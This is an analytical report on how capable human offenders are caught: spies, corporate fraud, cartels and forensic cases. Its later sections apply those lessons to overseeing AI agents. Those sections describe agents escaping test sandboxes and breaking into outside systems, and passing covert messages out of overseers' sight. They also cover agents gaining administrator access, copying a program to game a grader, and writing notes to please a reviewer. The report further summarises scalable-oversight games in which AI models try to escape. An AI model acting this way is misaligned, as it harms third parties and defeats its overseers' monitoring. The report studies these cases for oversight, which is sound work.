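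Montes adapted to the checks she expected. Guards at the DIA inspected bags at random, so she took no classified documents out of the building. Ames, by contrast, knew that the CIA had stopped searching packages, and he carried several pounds of classified documents out of its headquarters for a single delivery. Montes believed that the DIA could trace what she looked up, so she kept to subjects that her work could explain. After an investigator asked about her loyalty in 1986, she became more guarded about her political opinions. In 1992 she used the Privacy Act to request her own security file, and the DIA gave it to her.

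But Montes also had none of the unexplained wealth that helped to expose Ames. She spied out of anger at American policy in Latin America and said she would have refused payment. A financial check would have found a frugal woman with a modest flat. Her lack of suspicious money protected her as well as any skill could have, but she had not planned it as protection.

The DIA had some warnings about her. A background investigation in 1986 raised concerns about falsification and her trustworthiness, but officials disagreed about whether security or personnel staff should handle them, and took no formal action. In 1991 she admitted she had given false information when she applied for the job. In April 1996 a colleague reported his suspicion that she was helping Cuban intelligence influence American opinion after Cuba shot down Brothers to the Rescue aircraft. A DIA agent interviewed her seven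 months later. Other officials confirmed her account, and he could not substantiate the allegation.

By 1998 investigators were looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in American intelligence. They first judged that the agent probably worked at the CIA, the same wrong guess the FBI made about Hanssen. One of the best leads was the agent's trip to the American naval base at Guantánamo, but the military routinely destroyed passenger records after six months. The inspectors also found at least 11 examples where managers' indifference hindered information sharing.

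Most of the review's account of how investigators identified Montes is redacted. At her last interview, FBI agents told her that a senior Cuban intelligence official had provided information that implicated her, though what agents tell a suspect is not always reliable. She was arrested less than a year after coming under investigation. The DIA's director pressed for the arrest after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because she was about to join a team supporting the war in Afghanistan.

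| | Hanssen | Ames | Montes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First spying to arrest | 21 years, about 9 of them active | Almost 9 years | More than 16 years |
| Money received | Over $600,000 | About $2.5 million | No evidence of large payments |
| Visible warning signs | Unexplained cash, security breaches | Lavish spending, drinking, unreported contacts | False statements, a colleague's suspicions |
| Checks passed while spying or between periods of spying | One background reinvestigation | Two polygraphs, one background reinvestigation | One polygraph, three background investigations |
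| What led to discovery | Information that reached the FBI in 2000 | A colleague's tip, then bank records | A search for an unknown agent, perhaps with a Cuban source |

Of the three, Montes is the best case for skill. One Pentagon counterintelligence official told the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General that "we only really catch the dumb spies", and that the government had caught her by luck. The official may be right about dumb spies, but can't know this from experience, because nobody can observe how clever the undetected spies are.

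### What a long career says about skill

A long career is good evidence of skill only if the checks were strong. In a made-up example, weak checks have a 10% chance each year of catching a careless spy and a 5% chance of catching a careful one. With strong checks, the yearly chances are 50% and 25%. In both cases, the careful spy's risk is half the careless spy's.

| | Careless spy lasts nine years | Careful spy lasts nine years | Ratio |
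|---|---|---|---|
| Weak checks | 39% | 63% | 1.6 |
| Strong checks | 0.2% | 7.5% | 38 |

When checks are strong, almost any spy who goes nine years without arrest is careful, but when checks are weak, a careless spy is almost as likely to last that long as a careful one. Hanssen faced very few checks, so the length of his career is weak evidence of his ability. His behaviour is better evidence, and much of that behaviour was poor. Montes lasted longer, at sixteen years, and faced more checks, though the DIA's were hardly strong. Even under weak checks, a careful spy would be 2.4 times as likely as a careless one to last sixteen years.

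In the example, replacing weak checks with strong ones cuts the careful spy's chance of lasting nine years from 63% to 7.5%. Skill and weak checks both contributed to the 63%, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

Adding checks does not always improve detection. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General listed the lack of a polygraph among the FBI's main failures, but a polygraph might have cleared Hanssen. Ames passed two while he was spying, and Montes passed one. In 1991 Ames showed signs of deception in his first session but passed a second four days later. In 1993 FBI specialists reviewed the charts from his 1986 test and thought they showed deception that the CIA's examiner had missed.

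These cases are a biased test of the polygraph, because a spy who fails one is unlikely to have a long career. The polygraph may also deter people from spying. Ames said he might not have started if he had known that he would face one the next year. The CIA dismissed Howard in 1983 after he made damaging admissions during a polygraph, before he is thought to have contacted the KGB. The test succeeded, but he then betrayed the CIA's operations, partly out of bitterness at losing his job.

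### Do inspectors blame the institution too readily?

Hindsight affects these inquiries as it did the one into Madoff's fraud, and inspectors also have practical reasons to concentrate on the institution. They can recommend changes to it, such as having the FBI audit its computers, but they have no control over how skilled future spies are. The House committee that requested the Montes review also asked for ways to correct weaknesses, which assumes that there were some.

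The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote that almost nine years of undetected spying "indicates, on its face, a failure of the system". By that reasoning, a long career could never be evidence of skill. But even a good system with a small chance of missing each spy will miss some for a decade.

The warning signs were also less distinctive at the time than they look now. In 1988 a CIA investigator reviewed 90 employees from an office that the KGB might have penetrated, and narrowed them to ten suspects. He reported that there were so many "problem personalities" that nobody stood out. Before Ames began spying, the CIA sent him for counselling about his drinking, and the counsellor apparently told him that many of his colleagues had worse problems.

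The case against the agencies doesn't depend only on hindsight, though. The FBI never asked Hanssen for a financial form. The warning from Hanssen's brother-in-law and the tip about Ames both came years before the arrests. In 1986, when Ames was already spying, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board criticised the CIA division that handled Soviet operations for being unable to imagine that one of its officers could be a spy. The CIA's director passed on the criticism in strong terms, but it made little difference to the search.

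The harder objection is that the ablest spies may never have been found. Some evidence suggests that spies can stay hidden for a very long time. In the late 1980s, an FBI team that reviewed old allegations concluded that there had been two penetrations of the FBI before 1964. Whether a spy stays hidden may also depend on how discreetly the foreign service uses the information. The hunts that eventually caught Ames and Hanssen began because the Soviets arrested so many American sources at once. If the KGB had been more patient, the CIA and FBI might have had no reason to look. The three cases show that weak checks are enough to let a careless insider last for years, but they can't show that better checks would catch a careful one.

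### The FBI after Hanssen

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) found that the FBI had made real but incomplete changes. It had set up a unit to look for spies in its own ranks, but had also given the unit two other programmes to run. A new office collected reports of security breaches. The FBI still had no fully working central store of damaging information about employees, and the spy-hunting unit might never hear about some of it.

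By then another FBI employee, the intelligence analyst Leandro Aragoncillo, had passed on secrets. Over three and a half months he used his work computer to download and print 101 sensitive documents about the Philippines, which he sent to current and former Philippine officials. He was arrested in September 2005, pleaded guilty and received a ten-year sentence. The inspectors saw similarities with Hanssen's conduct.

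One case is not enough evidence to credit the reforms with the difference between nine years and three and a half months. The shorter figure covers only the downloading described in the criminal complaint. Anyone who started spying after Hanssen's arrest in 2001 and was caught by 2007 must have had a short career, because too little time had passed for a long one.

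## How are capable offenders caught in the end?

Capable offenders are often caught in ways that require little skill from the people overseeing them. A colleague talks, an accomplice confesses, small risks add up over many offences, or a new technique makes old evidence readable. The FBI, for example, identified Robert Hanssen after it received information about him, so no investigator had to outwit him. Each of these routes can expose someone much cleverer than the overseer, but each also misses certain kinds of capable offender.

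### People who already know

In the course of her job, a payroll clerk may come across a fraud that an auditor would have to search for. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who exposes corporate fraud. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first set events in motion, which was not always the person who became famous for it. For example, they credit the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

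The company itself revealed the fraud in about 30% of cases, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table covers the other 152 cases.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
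| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job includes checking companies' accounts, together exposed about as many frauds as employees did. Short sellers' share is partly a guess, because they seldom identify themselves. Dyck and colleagues credited them whenever bets against a company had risen unusually high just before the news broke. Employees' share may be too low, because some may have secretly tipped off a journalist or an analyst.

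Employees and industry regulators have an advantage in detecting fraud because they come across it while doing other work. A safety engineer can discover that managers are hiding a fault without knowing more about accounting than the finance director. A tax office gets similar help when an employer reports someone's wages.

People who know about a fraud may still not report it, because doing so can hurt their careers. Among employees who reported a fraud and gave their names, 82% alleged that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Auditors also had little reason to speak up. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with 14% to 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out in some other way.

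Money seems to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the American False Claims Act, a person who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Judging from the percentages, the health-care figure represents about 7 of 17 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 64%. The difference remained after Dyck and colleagues adjusted for other features of the industries, but health-care fraud may still be easier for staff to notice.

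Auditors' share of the exposures rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Dyck and colleagues link the rise to a 2002 standard that gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, but Arthur Andersen's former clients were getting new auditors at the same time, which could also explain much of it.

Tips matter even more inside ordinary organisations. They exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's 2026 survey of occupational fraud. ACFE found that people most often sent tips by web form (46%) or email (34%), so many of them could report a fraud without speaking to a manager.

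These percentages cover only the frauds that were exposed. Employees revealed 12% of all 216 corporate cases. Dyck and colleagues later estimated that only a third of corporate frauds come to light, which would mean that employees expose about 4% of the total. A tip requires a witness who understands what they have seen and is willing to report it. There may be no such witness if an accountant has sole charge of the books, or if the people who saw a senior executive's fraud are afraid to talk. Somebody also has to act on the tip, and for years nobody properly followed up the tips about Bernard Madoff or Aldrich Ames.

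### Accomplices with a reason to confess

Accomplices know more than any other witness, but they usually have as much to lose as the offender. To overcome this, competition authorities have tried rewarding the first member of a cartel to confess. A cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree to fix prices or share out customers. Its members may be large companies with excellent lawyers, but each holds evidence against the rest.

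Under a leniency programme, the first member to report the cartel can escape punishment. The United States introduced one in 1978 and strengthened it in 1993, and the European Union followed in 1996. A made-up example shows why such an offer can work. Suppose a firm in a two-member cartel expects to earn another $30 million from it, and has a 15% chance of being caught and fined $100 million. If it trusts its partner, staying silent is worth

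30 − 0.15 × 100 = $15 million

Confessing brings no fine and no further profit, so the firm stays silent. But if the partner confesses first, the firm pays the whole fine and earns nothing more. If the chance of that is *q*, staying silent is worth

(1 − q) × 15 − q × 100

This is negative once *q* is above 13%, so even a firm that is 85% sure of its partner should confess. If the authority never found a cartel on its own, the firm should still confess once *q* was above 23%. In this example, the members' distrust of each other matters more than the authority's skill. In practice the two are connected, because many firms apply for leniency only after an investigation has begun.

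### How many cartels do the authorities find?

The best-known estimate, from Bryant and Eckard's *Price Fixing* (1991), is that American federal authorities had no more than a 13% to 17% chance of indicting a price-fixing cartel in a given year. Bryant and Eckard calculated this from how long known cartels had lasted. If a cartel's risk of ending is the same every year, its average lifetime in years is one divided by that risk, so an average of six years implies a yearly risk of about 17%.

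Cartels also end because their members fall out, and durations alone can't separate those cases from discoveries. Harrington and Wei give an example in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration…*. Suppose 15% of cartels end each year. If the authorities discover 12% a year, they eventually catch 80% of cartels, and if they discover 3% a year, they catch only 20%. The discovered cartels would have the same average lifetime in both cases. Many researchers have nevertheless treated this yearly rate of about 15% as the chance of being caught in a given year, and Harrington admits he made the same mistake in an earlier paper.

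Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, used a different method, capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals. A biologist catches 100 fish, marks them and puts them back. If a later catch of 50 fish includes 10 with marks, the first catch probably took about a fifth of the fish in the lake, so the lake holds about 500. Ormosi treated each year of enforcement by the European Commission as a catch, and each firm it found in a cartel as a marked fish. By 2005 the Commission had found 492 firms, 94 of them more than once.

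Firms can drop out between catches, so the model has to estimate two probabilities. One is *p*, the chance that the Commission catches a firm in a given year. The other is *φ*, the chance that a firm it could catch this year is one it could still catch next year. For a firm caught in year 1, the probability that the Commission misses it in year 2 and catches it again in year 3 is

φ₁ × (1 − p₂) × φ₂ × p₃

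Ormosi wrote a similar expression for every firm's history and chose the values that made all the histories together most likely. The estimated yearly chance of detection was under 20% in all but three years and often under 10%. Ormosi later extended the data to 588 firms and to 2009, and got a similar result.

The working paper concludes that less than a fifth of cartels are discovered, but its estimates are yearly. A firm that faced an independent 15% risk each year for six years would have a 62% chance of being caught at least once. However, the estimates cover only firms that the Commission has caught at some time. They leave out firms that hid well enough never to be caught, so the average yearly risk for all cartel members is probably lower.

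In the year after being caught, a firm had only a 29% chance of remaining catchable, compared with 88% in other years. Some of the firms that were no longer catchable had presumably given up price fixing or gone out of business. Others may have learned to hide better, and the model doesn't separate them from the firms that stopped.

### Did leniency help?

*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) looked for the effects of a stronger leniency programme in 20 years of American cases. Discoveries should have jumped at first if the programme exposed existing cartels, then fallen below their old level if it also deterred new ones. The results were consistent with both effects.

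The jump is easier to interpret than the fall. If an authority that used to find 20 cartels a year now finds 10, there may be half as many cartels, or cartels may have become twice as hard to find. Miller's conclusion about deterrence depends on a model of how cartels form and end.

However, *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow's study of more than 500 cartels that the American government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, found that the stronger leniency policy had no significant effect on whether cartels broke up. Both findings could be right if leniency mainly brings in reports of cartels that have already failed, because a firm in a failed cartel gives up no profits by confessing. Zhou and Gartner's *Delays in Leniency Application* found that members of European cartels often applied for leniency long after the cartel had collapsed. So leniency probably does more to expose failed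 conspiracies than to break up successful ones.

Catching offenders through their accomplices depends on divided loyalties, which not every group has. Relatives may protect each other whatever the authorities offer, and the members of a profitable cartel may all prefer to keep it going. Someone who works alone has no accomplice to fear, and neither does a manager whose staff help with a fraud without knowing it.

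### Small risks that add up

Even an offender with no witnesses or accomplices faces some risk each time. If the risk per offence is *p* and the offences are independent, the chance of being caught at least once in *n* offences is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each offence carries a 5% risk of being caught, someone who commits 20 offences has a 64% chance of being caught at least once. An offender skilled enough to halve the risk per offence has a 40% chance of being caught after 20 offences, but a 72% chance after 50.

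| Risk per offence | 20 offences | 50 offences | 100 offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 92% | 99% |
| 2.5% | 40% | 72% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 22% | 39% |

When the risk of being caught for each offence is small, halving it roughly doubles the number of offences a person can commit before they are more likely than not to have been caught. In this case, the number rises from about 14 to about 28. An offender who treats each success as a reason to continue will soon lose that advantage by offending more, as the most frequent offenders in Alfred Blumstein's research seem to have done.

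The formula assumes that getting away with one offence is no evidence about the risk of the next. This is wrong if some offenders have found a gap that the checks never cover. Suppose half of all offenders face a 10% risk each time and the other half face none. The average risk for a first offence is still 5%, but after 20 offences the authorities will have caught only 44% of the offenders instead of 64%, and they will never catch more than half. Repeating a weak check doesn't help if it always fails for the same reason, as the SEC's five inquiries into Madoff seem to have done.

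The risk of being caught can also change from one offence to the next. Practice may lower it, though the prisoners Ouellet and Bouchard studied showed little sign of that. But repetition can raise it, because investigators can compare cases and find common features. Twelve suspicious payments to the same supplier are harder to explain as errors than one. When repetition raises the risk, the formula underestimates the chance of being caught.

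Repeated offending therefore exposes people who can't or won't stop. It is much less likely to expose someone who commits one large offence and retires, or whose job offers a large return from each offence. A treasurer who diverts $1 million in a single transfer risks detection once, while a cashier who steals $100 at a time would need 10,000 thefts to take as much.

### Evidence that becomes readable later

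Offenders who know how investigators work can avoid the checks in use at the time, but they can't plan around a method that doesn't exist yet. In 2018 police in California arrested Joseph DeAngelo, a former police officer, as the Golden State Killer. He later pleaded guilty to 13 murders, and he had also committed dozens of rapes in the 1970s, some while he was still an officer. His job would have taught him what detectives could then do with crime scene evidence, but forensic DNA profiling was barely in use when he committed his last known murder in 1986.

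The authorities had kept biological evidence from some of the crimes. Investigators compared a DNA profile from it with profiles that members of the public had uploaded to a genealogy website. They found some of the killer's distant relatives, whom he may never have met, and worked through the family trees until they reached DeAngelo. A fresh sample of his DNA confirmed the match. He had avoided arrest for these crimes for more than 40 years after the first murder.

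A famous solved case can't show how often this happens. Jennifer Doleac's *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime* (2017) used the different dates at which American states expanded their databases, and found that the databases deterred offenders whose profiles were on file and reduced crime rates. That suggests offenders take the risk of identification seriously, but it doesn't show how many old cases the databases solve, or whether they work as well against the most capable offenders. An ordinary database search also requires the offender's profile to be on file, and it may not be if the police have never arrested them. The genealogy search avoided that problem in DeAngelo's case.

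Financial records can come to reveal offences in the same way, as the dates and prices of backdated share options did after Lie's research. Dyck and colleagues' list of frauds from 1996 to 2004 includes no backdating cases, because shareholders had not yet begun to sue over the practice.

Stored evidence can't help solve an offence that left no trace, or whose traces someone has thrown away. DeAngelo might never have been identified if the authorities had discarded their old evidence. Investigators hunting for Ana Montes lost a good lead because the military had destroyed its old passenger records.

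## Which of these findings bear on overseeing AI?

AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out long tasks, some lasting more than a day, with little supervision. They write and run code, read company files and log in to other systems. They sometimes cheat, mislead the people they work for, or do much more than anyone asked. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. It counts 25 in which the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it.

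### AI systems as insiders

Several researchers have compared such agents to human insiders. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, call the risk from AI models in sensitive jobs "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff. By their definition, an insider has authorised access and does damage with it, deliberately or not. AI models increasingly have such access. They run on classified US networks, and the military's GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. In experiments, models have also leaked information, blackmailed people and sabotaged work.

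Because the definition doesn't require intent, it would also cover a faulty backup program that sends files to the wrong address. So we can't infer from AI models meeting it how they would behave or how easy they would be to catch. Many of the experiments also put models in artificial situations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that models may not act the same way in real use. METR's list is better evidence of how they do act there. It excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and METR believes that most of the 24 cases it took from public documents happened in real use.

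*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes a more cautious comparison, describing a scheming AI as "somewhat analogous" to a human insider. The researchers checked a safety case (a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use) against official British guidance on insiders. The safety case had overlooked the chance that an AI might influence employees or open the company's systems to an outsider. The researchers also noted that an agent without motives may never scheme.

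*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) goes furthest and calls the analogy "precise". It argues that the most dangerous human insiders sincerely hold a slightly wrong version of their organisation's goals, and that no test before release can detect an AI agent with the same flaw. Hanssen, Ames and Montes don't fit this description, since all three knew they were betraying their employers. The claim about testing is true by definition, because it covers only agents that behave well in every test.

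Tests before release catch some unsafe models, but we can't infer from the number caught how many others pass. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). In internal tests, the model had reportedly tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

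METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* applies criminal investigators' test of means, motive and opportunity to the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make it hard to shut down. It expected that to change within months.

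### Searching old records again

The estimate of undetected corporate fraud after Arthur Andersen's collapse relied on a sudden rise in scrutiny and on old accounts that still existed. AI developers can preserve past records better than most employers, since they can keep transcripts of everything an agent wrote and did. They also had a similar sudden rise in scrutiny in July 2026.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Two days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching its own past tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations in six of 141,006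 test runs, across three incidents.

In the tests, Claude was instructed to attack a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The two victims that Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed anything.

The search had also missed a fourth incident. Anthropic's staff found it in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, in a set that the search had left out. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

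| What the agents did | When | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Left each other messages on an OpenAI server without permission | From 12 May | An internal team saw some of it in late May, and a security alert followed on 27 June |
| Broke into Hugging Face | From 11 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
| Broke into three organisations during Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic searched its past tests on 23 and 24 July |
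| Broke into other organisations' systems during another Anthropic test | January | Anthropic gathered transcripts for METR in August |
| Cheated more and more during an OpenAI training run | Before the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI reviewed the training afterwards |

Anthropic's ordinary monitoring had found none of its four incidents, but a sample of four is consistent with a true detection probability of anything up to about 60%. The incidents are also closer to one failure than to four, because the same outside company had built all the test environments. If monitoring had stopped other agents before they did any harm, the four would not include those cases.

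### Closer checks on a random sample

Anthropic searched for one kind of violation, agents that had reached the internet. To learn how often agents cheat or mislead people overall, an overseer could closely examine a random sample of past work, as tax authorities do with tax returns. Suppose a developer draws 2,000 transcripts at random, and thorough reviewers find violations in 30 of them. If routine monitoring had flagged 10 of those 30, it catches about a third of violations, or less if the reviewers also missed some.

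Random samples are much worse at finding rare offences. A random 3,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had only a 12% chance of including any of the six in which Claude broke into real systems. If reviewers found nothing in 3,000 runs, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1 in 1,000, which would still allow up to about 141 violations in the full set. The IRS eased a similar problem by auditing a larger share of the richest taxpayers. AI reviewers could likewise sample more runs from agents with wide access, or from tasks that give agents an incentive to cheat.

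OpenAI's investigation suggests which tasks those are. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved before. OpenAI found this pattern afterwards, but it could have listed the unsolved tasks beforehand.

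Outsiders can check a sample only if they get complete records, because the sample is no longer random if the developer chooses which transcripts to share. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the Hugging Face attack independently. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR (2026) reported that it had pointed out gaps in the data and that OpenAI then supplied a fuller set.

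The public record has a similar bias. Of the 24 cases that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's publications and three from OpenAI's. A company that looks harder and publishes more will have a longer record, just as recorded drug offences depend on how hard the police look for them. The counts therefore don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

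### Running the same case again

An overseer can also return an AI agent to an earlier point in a case, change the evidence in front of it, and see what it does, which no detective can do with a person. Anthropic did this with three of its incidents, and the results changed its view of them. In July it had called them closer to operational failures than to model failures. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether the systems they were attacking were real.

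In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. When Anthropic reran it with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. An internal research model originally broke off its attack once it realised that the target was real, but it kept going in most reruns, so Anthropic thinks the original outcome may have been lucky.

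Luck is hard to separate from character this way in human cases, because nobody can rerun Hanssen's career to see how often he would have lasted until 2001. Anthropic also built a simulated version of one test to compare models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because a model may behave differently in a simulation.

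### Checks that stop too early

Random tax audits missed much of the evasion by rich Americans because auditors seldom examined their businesses. General audits of AI will also miss violations if they don't examine the places where those violations happen.

Training has often worked like that. Developers train agents partly by giving them tasks and rewarding good results, and an automatic grader that scores only the result doesn't check how the agent got it. In one OpenAI task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software. It exploited a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original program and received a high reward. After the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI knew what to look for, it improved its monitoring methods. It then found that this kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

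Anthropic had a similar gap in its pre-release checks, which gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as that in the four incidents. The checks had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within the rules and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

Complexity is only part of the problem. In the first three incidents, Claude got into the victims' systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, which an expert reading the transcripts could have recognised. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally had automated tools review only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

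More thorough checks can find many problems. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and reviewed them. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or loopholes that let a model cheat. Anthropic has also tested its newer monitors on the old incidents. Those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but some that review transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case. The successes are only partly encouraging, because Anthropic built these monitors after it knew what had gone wrong.

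### Access and trust

Most of the fraudsters in Cummings and colleagues' study relied on access or simple workarounds, not technical skill. This finding carries over to AI only if an agent's position determines what it can reach and who checks it. That was largely true in Anthropic's tests, where Claude didn't have to break out of anything because the connection to the internet was already open. Trust also played a part. One of the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's malicious software belonged to a security company whose scanner apparently treated packages from that public library as safe to install.

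OpenAI's agents needed much more skill. They were supposed to have no internet access, and they got it by exploiting previously unknown security flaws. But from the start, OpenAI let them use an internet-connected server for installing software. Later they found Hugging Face users' login credentials that were already publicly exposed.

Skilled agents can also give themselves more access. A cashier can't promote herself to finance director, but OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over part of the company's research systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. So an overseer who assesses only the access an agent has been given may underestimate what it can reach.

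Limiting access still helps, whatever an agent's motives are. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

### Warnings that nobody followed up

Madoff and Ames lasted for years partly because people who had noticed something wrong couldn't get anyone to act on it. The same thing can happen with AI if warnings go only to people who don't understand them or can't stop the work.

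In late May 2026 an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents using the board to move through the network, but decided that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity overloaded the server until it failed. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and testing resumed. The people in charge of that response didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. By 8 July the agents had built another one, and on 11 July they were running their own code on Hugging Face's systems.

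OpenAI concedes that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner. As with Madoff, though, the alert looks much clearer in hindsight. If the staff on duty had been dealing with dozens of harmless alerts, letting the test continue may have been reasonable.

False alarms are a serious problem at this scale. When Anthropic scanned its 481 million transcripts, the first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The four incidents took place in seven runs, so there were about 1.3 million flagged transcripts for each run involved in an incident. No human team could read 9.2 million transcripts, so Anthropic had Claude review them. The first stage was deliberately broad. A narrower filter would have raised fewer false alarms but might have missed an incident.

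Smaller numbers of warnings have overwhelmed people too. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's monitors were flagging flawed training environments faster than its staff could deal with them. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives, and those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. But in February, when staff noticed a model writing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned, the company responded quickly by undoing three days of training. The notes suggested that the model was trying to please whoever graded its work.

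Clever concealment has played a small part in the known cases. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its four incidents. In five of METR's 44 cases, the agent did something that could have fooled its user even on a closer look. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all of the cases. These lists have the same weakness as the record of caught spies, because they would probably omit a case in which an agent did erase the evidence. METR can't rule out much worse incidents that companies didn't report or catch.

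Some of the reasons people ignore warnings about other people don't apply to warnings about AI. A bullying executive can frighten a subordinate into silence, but an AI agent can't fire the engineer who reports it. But the agent's developer can put pressure on outside critics. METR depends on AI companies much as auditors depend on their clients. It let the four companies in its 2026 assessment withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their confidential information. It also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. Those companies had no right to approve the final report, but when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

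## Where does the comparison between human offenders and AI fail?

The studies of intelligence and arrest compare people a few dozen IQ points apart. The low-scoring and high-scoring Finnish men differed by about 39 points on average. The police, auditors and tax inspectors who try to catch offenders come from the same range. An AI system could become far more capable than anyone who checks its work, and no human study covers a capability gap of that size. Beaver and colleagues' estimate cannot be usefully extended that far. It would put the odds of arrest for a man ten standard deviations above average at about a third of the average man's, but their data included nobody like him.

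A wide gap makes detection harder, but some of the other differences between AI systems and people make it easier.

### Overseers weaker than the AI they check

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had AI models of different strengths play games against each other, one as the overseer and the other trying to defeat oversight. They rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the overseer's rating is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, then

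P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The overseer wins half the time against an opponent with an equal rating, 24% of the time against one rated 200 points higher, and 9% of the time against one rated 400 points higher.

A model can be better at one game than at another, so Engels and colleagues gave each model a separate rating for each role in each game. They fitted lines relating those ratings to the model's general rating, which came from a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The table shows their estimates of how often oversight would succeed against an opponent whose general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's.

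| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success | As models become more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one secret killer | 13.5% | Both sides improve, the villagers faster |
| Debate | A judge must pick the debater who is defending the true answer | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters don't |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that the opponent has planted in a program | 10.0% | Both sides improve, the opponent faster |
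| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% | Overseers improve, the escaping AI hardly does |

These estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. This can help only if every step works.

Debate seems to be the safest of the four games, but a judge could be right half the time by guessing. The overseer would lose roughly nine times in ten in the other three games, even though extra capability helps the overseer more than its opponent in two of them.

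The coding game separates committing an offence from hiding it. Stronger models won more often, but only because the flaws they planted were more likely to work. Among flaws that worked, the overseer was no more likely to miss those from stronger models. The 10% estimate is also odd, because even the strongest models won only about half their matches against the weakest overseers. It seems to depend on extending the fitted lines to models stronger than any that played.

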